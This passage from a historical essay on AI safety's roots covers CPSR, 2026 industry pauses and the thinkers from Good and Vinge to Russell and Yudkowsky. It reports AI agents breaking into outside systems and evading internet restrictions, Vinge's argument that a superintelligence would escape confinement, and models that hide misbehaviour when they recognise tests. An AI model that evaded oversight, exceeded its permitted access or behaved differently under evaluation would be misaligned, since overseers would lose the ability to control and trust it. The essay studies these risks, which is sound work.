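### What CPSR achieved

CPSR tried to change policy by informing the public. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces its beginnings to a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, where Severo Ornstein and colleagues were worried about nuclear war. The group chose its name in 1982 and registered as a non-profit in 1983. The notice of its closure, Public Sphere Project's *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, says the group began in 1981 to question Strategic Computing, but DARPA did not announce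 that program until 1983.

The founders copied Physicians for Social Responsibility, an older group that used its members' professional standing to argue against nuclear war. They studied military plans, published a newsletter, trained speakers and toured the country with a slide show. They also circulated the essays Parnas wrote when he resigned. Members argued about whether to call automated weapons wrong or merely unworkable. Smith, the first president, strongly favoured technical arguments. These gave computer scientists an authority they lacked on purely moral questions, but an argument that a machine is unreliable loses its force if someone builds a reliable one.

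CPSR peaked in 1988–89 with 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters. As the Cold War ended, it lost money and its membership fell, reaching 1,800 by 1995. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group that campaigned for freedom online, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties. The gift probably saved CPSR, but it also helped move its work away from weapons. According to Stanford Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* (2025), CPSR had branches in at least 30 countries during the 1990s. It dissolved in 2013.

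It is hard to show that CPSR changed nuclear policy. It spread criticism of SDI widely, but Congress had its own experts, and the Soviet collapse removed much of the reason for the program. The clearest victories that Finn and DuPont mention were outside nuclear policy. CPSR lobbied successfully for a computer-chip consortium to consult environmental groups and labour unions. The FBI also dropped an upgrade to its national crime database after CPSR criticised it, although the evidence that CPSR caused this comes from the group's own president. Neither case involved a Soviet rival, so the FBI could drop its upgrade without worrying that the Soviet Union would gain an advantage.

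### The pauses of 2026

In 1972 waiting meant continuing research and putting off safeguards, whereas in 2026 some AI companies delayed parts of their research while they worked on safeguards.

In February, Anthropic moved in the other direction. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and said it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The table's reasoning about countries applies here to companies. A company that is level with or behind its rivals expects to lose by holding back alone.

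The summer's accidents then led both Anthropic and OpenAI to stop some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

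On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had promised to match it. Coordination requires several companies to act together, and the evaluators might make that easier by giving each company better evidence that the others were holding back. Fredkin recalled a similar argument for outside checks in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ed Fredkin* (2006). A visiting general had approved a second computer to analyse data from a SAGE machine because he thought the SAGE machine would cover up its own mistakes.

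OpenAI stopped more of its work after 20 September, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported that month that the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. But competition continued, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announcing a new model on 30 September.

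The reasons for acting are now more concrete than they were at Villa Serbelloni. McCarthy could dismiss self-improving programs as too primitive to be dangerous, while Amodei wrote that AI's improvement of itself "is starting to happen across the industry". The companies can also point to real break-ins. Their opponents rely less on the argument that it is too early to act. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had on its own delayed a model over safety concerns. President Trump said on 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

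Money may be a motive on every side, as Powell thought it was in 1972, but the sums are now much larger. Michie wanted £4,000 for his study, while Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A company that pauses loses time and sales, which is some evidence that it takes the danger seriously. The evidence is not conclusive, because a pause may also reassure customers and regulators.

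Governments have agreed to less than the companies have. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Such a channel could help each government find out whether an incident was an accident or an attack, but it does not require either country to hold back. The next exchange is due by November.

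## What later AI safety researchers inherited and what they rediscovered

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. The story closely resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but Bostrom could have arrived at the idea independently. Quotations, citations and credits are much better evidence of influence than resemblance alone.

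### Good's paragraph

The best-documented line of influence starts with Good's 1965 paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk for a NASA symposium. He used "singularity" for the point at which machines cleverer than people make the future impossible to predict. His list of sources includes Good but not Wiener, Turing, Weizenbaum or Parnas.

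Vinge thought Good had not followed his idea to its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. He also argued that nobody could safely confine one. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have the equivalent of about 2,700 years to plan while they considered one of its suggestions for a day, and eventually some of its helpful advice would set it free.

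Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known writers on AI risk, credited Vinge in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), recalling that he read a passage by Vinge and thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Both men posted in an email discussion that month, according to *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Yudkowsky accepted that the singularity might kill everyone, but at the time he called it the only sane way to go rather than warning against it. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute to build safe advanced AI, and it focused mainly on the dangers only later.

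*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) begins with Good's paragraph but leaves out the condition that the machine be docile. The omission is less important because the report is about speed, and a footnote says that a powerful AI could be good or bad depending on its goals. Yudkowsky replaces Good's "unquestionably" with an open question about how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. He compares this process to the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The reaction would have died out if that average had been below 1, and nobody knows the corresponding number for AI.

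Bostrom quoted Good's paragraph in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which took the argument to a much wider audience. Researchers still start from it, as Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* does.

### Russell's use of Wiener and Turing

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has repeatedly quoted Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine. The quotation opens a 2016 paper he wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others on machines that learn what people want. Russell quotes it again in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), along with Turing's remark about turning off the power at strategic moments.

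These quotations meet the test for influence, although an author can find a good quotation after reaching an idea independently. Russell had other sources too. The textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig discusses Weizenbaum's book and, according to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, describes Yudkowsky's argument that designers should, from the start, build in a desire not to harm people.

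Russell's remedy differs from the one Wiener proposed in 1960. Wiener wanted people to get the purpose right before they started the machine, while Russell wants the machine to remain unsure of it. He and his colleagues showed in 2017 how this could make a machine accept an off switch. Suppose that a machine thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of costing him 10. It has three options:

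- Carry out the plan at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Let the owner decide: 0.6 × 10 = 6

A machine that is unsure whether its plan is good does best by letting its owner decide whether to stop it, because he will stop the plan only if it is bad. This assumes that he can tell, but an owner as poorly informed as Wiener's operator might stop a good plan or allow a bad one. Once a machine is certain its plan is good, it gains nothing by waiting for him.

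### Weizenbaum, CPSR and autonomous weapons

CPSR acknowledged its debts by naming its annual award after Wiener and giving it to Parnas in 1987 and Weizenbaum in 1988. Marc Rotenberg, who had run its Washington office, founded the Electronic Privacy Information Center in 1994 and later worked on AI policy. Terrell Bynum, a philosopher who has written several histories of computer ethics, credits Weizenbaum's book and lectures with inspiring many of the people who developed the field. But Walter Maner did not build on Wiener's work when he named the field in the mid-1970s. Bynum later argued that Wiener had laid its foundations in 1950.

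Lucy Suchman is the clearest link between the Cold War critics and the campaigns on autonomous weapons. She was one of the three CPSR members who criticized DARPA's Strategic Computing plan, and she later joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Academics founded that group in 2009, and it helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. At a United Nations meeting in 2016, Suchman argued that telling soldiers from civilians depends on judging a situation as it unfolds, which nobody can fully specify in a program. The three critics had made much the same objection to expert systems.

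The link between Weizenbaum and the campaign is weaker. Many campaigners say a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, which is close to Weizenbaum's moral argument. But they could also have drawn this view from the laws of war or religious teaching.

### Did the software arguments survive?

A quarter of a century after Smith wrote about the limits of proving programs correct, the Singularity Institute made a similar distinction. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) says that nobody can guarantee the outcome of a machine's actions in the world. Someone inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue could not prove that it would beat Kasparov, but might be able to show that it was looking for winning positions rather than losing ones. The institute therefore hoped to prove what an AI was *trying*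 to do.

Such a proof still needs a formal statement of the right goal. The paper acknowledged that human values were extremely complicated and suggested that an AI might learn them by observing people and asking questions. This is the same problem as that of Smith's refrigerator buyer, who cannot write down everything he wants. The paper cites Good and Vinge but not Smith, Parnas or Leveson, which suggests that it rediscovered the problem.

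Missing citations are imperfect evidence of independent rediscovery, because people can pick up ideas without learning who originated them. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia*, observed that much of Yudkowsky's best-known essay series closely matched existing academic work. In a 2015 list of research priorities for AI, Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark separated the question "Did I build the system right?" from "Did I build the right system?" Software engineers had used nearly the same pair of questions since at least the early 1980s.

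Later writers credited Leveson directly. In 2022 Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, drew lessons for AI from her work on system safety. *Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, a set of course notes, calls that work the root of today's AI safety cases. This overstates her role, since British regulators were requiring safety cases for dangerous industrial sites in the 1980s. On this evidence, AI safety researchers absorbed some general ideas from software engineering early, but mostly rediscovered the specific arguments of the 1980s.

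### Two histories and what they leave out

Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists new ideas up to 1993 about AI as a possible catastrophe. It includes fiction but not Wiener, Weizenbaum, CPSR or Parnas. It traces the problem of badly stated goals to Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots following a rule to serve, obey and protect people end up controlling every part of their lives and lobotomising anyone who resists. Williamson wrote this 13 years before Wiener's article, so Muehlhauser had some reason to leave Wiener out. But the timeline also omits Wiener's point that people might understand a fast machine too late to stop it.

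Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, who have all worked in AI safety, trace the field's history from Turing and Good to Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom in their 2023 chapter, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. They call most thought before 2000 "extremely speculative" and say that rigorous reasoning began afterwards. That description fits the people they chose, but Borning studied real false alarms and Parnas drew on years of work on military software. Including them would make the field's history look less like steady progress from speculation to evidence.

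The forerunners included in each history depend on the kind of danger it focuses on. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the field as all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under that definition, Weizenbaum would have a much stronger claim to a place in it. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres proposed a more hostile history. According to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), they traced the debate about AI and human extinction to seven ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism. Such a history may explain why certain people found the argument that AI threatens human survival attractive, but it cannot show whether that argument is right.

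Some historians object to looking for forerunners at all. In 1969 Quentin Skinner criticised scholars who care more about what an old text came to signify than about what its author meant. Wiener was writing for readers worried about automation and nuclear war, before AI safety existed as a field. The objection is a good reason not to call him an AI safety researcher, but it has less force against showing that Russell quoted him or asking whether his four steps are sound.

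Muehlhauser's readers raised more practical doubts. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, did not see how knowing who first had an idea would help anyone decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that knowing the history discourages hero worship and shows how often people reach these conclusions independently. The second benefit depends on the conclusions being independent, but many of these writers had read the same science fiction or knew of Samuel Butler. Another reader called the selection "cherry picked" because it left out sceptics. When Muehlhauser asked who had criticised such ideas before 1993, nobody in the discussion mentioned Arthur Samuel's reply to Wiener, which *Science* had published in 1960.

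### Warnings that failed or came too early

A list of ideas that seemed important in 2012 leaves out those that had turned out badly, such as a prediction in Wiener's 1949 letter to Walter Reuther. He guessed that automatic factories would cause a critical level of unemployment within 10 to 20 years, or much sooner if there was a war. The Korean War began in 1950, although it was probably smaller than the war he had in mind, and by 1953 American unemployment was below 3%. In 1969, 20 years after the letter, it was about 3.5%, and American factories employed more people than in 1949. A committee of scientists, economists and activists sent President Johnson a similar warning in 1964, and unemployment fell for most of the next five years.

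Weizenbaum expected speech recognition to be so expensive that only governments and a few very large companies could afford it, but by the 2010s phones included it at no extra charge.

Good was wrong about machines, and he was also too optimistic about researchers. In 1970 he hoped that they would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, but the first institute devoted to the subject did not open until 2000.

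Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. He also said that if he was wrong, computer hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s. Processor clock speeds stalled in the middle of that decade, but engineers kept increasing computing power by running more processors in parallel.

### What the early writers missed

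Most early writers assumed that a machine would have to get its knowledge from rules written by people or from its own experience, as Samuel's did. They did not foresee systems that would learn from vast amounts of human writing. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was a partial exception, as Burden and colleagues point out. In 1948 he described what was essentially a language model, which used the statistics of English to choose each new letter or word. But he did not suggest that a much larger version could answer questions or write programs.

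This gap affects Smith's argument about common sense. A language model is trained on so much text about refrigerators that it would probably infer that a buyer doesn't want one weighing a ton, but inferring what people want does not guarantee that the model will do it.

The early writers also expected governments to build the most powerful machines. Muehlhauser quotes a writer named Cade, who thought in 1966 that a superhuman machine would require "a major national effort". Good wanted the United Nations to control one, and the rival computers in *Colossus* belong to the superpowers. In Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, however, a private company makes the robots that destroy humanity. Vinge also mentioned economic competition. Later researchers have been slow to consider the role of companies. Bareis and colleagues found little discussion of the power of large technology companies in 81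 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI.

Almost nobody considered *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The closest early example is again fictional. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program fakes its own death to grow in secret. In 1984 Ken Thompson, who had worked out the chess endings, explained how a programmer could rig a compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine. Whenever the compiler recognised the login program, it would add a secret password that appeared nowhere in the source code. Thompson's example shows that software can behave differently when it recognises a situation, but a person would have had to plan the deception. By 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues were warning that an unsafe AI might imitate a safe one until it became powerful.

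Researchers have since measured how well real models can tell tests from ordinary use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models 1,000 records of both. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the real test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That year OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found evidence that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested.

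Parnas and the Eastport group disagreed about how much simulated battles could reveal about missile-defense software, but neither had to worry that the software would detect the simulation. Such detection could make tests understate how often a system misbehaves. Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it classifies as real and never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognizes 80% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 2% of them. If it also mistakes 10% of real cases for tests, it will misbehave in 9% of real cases.
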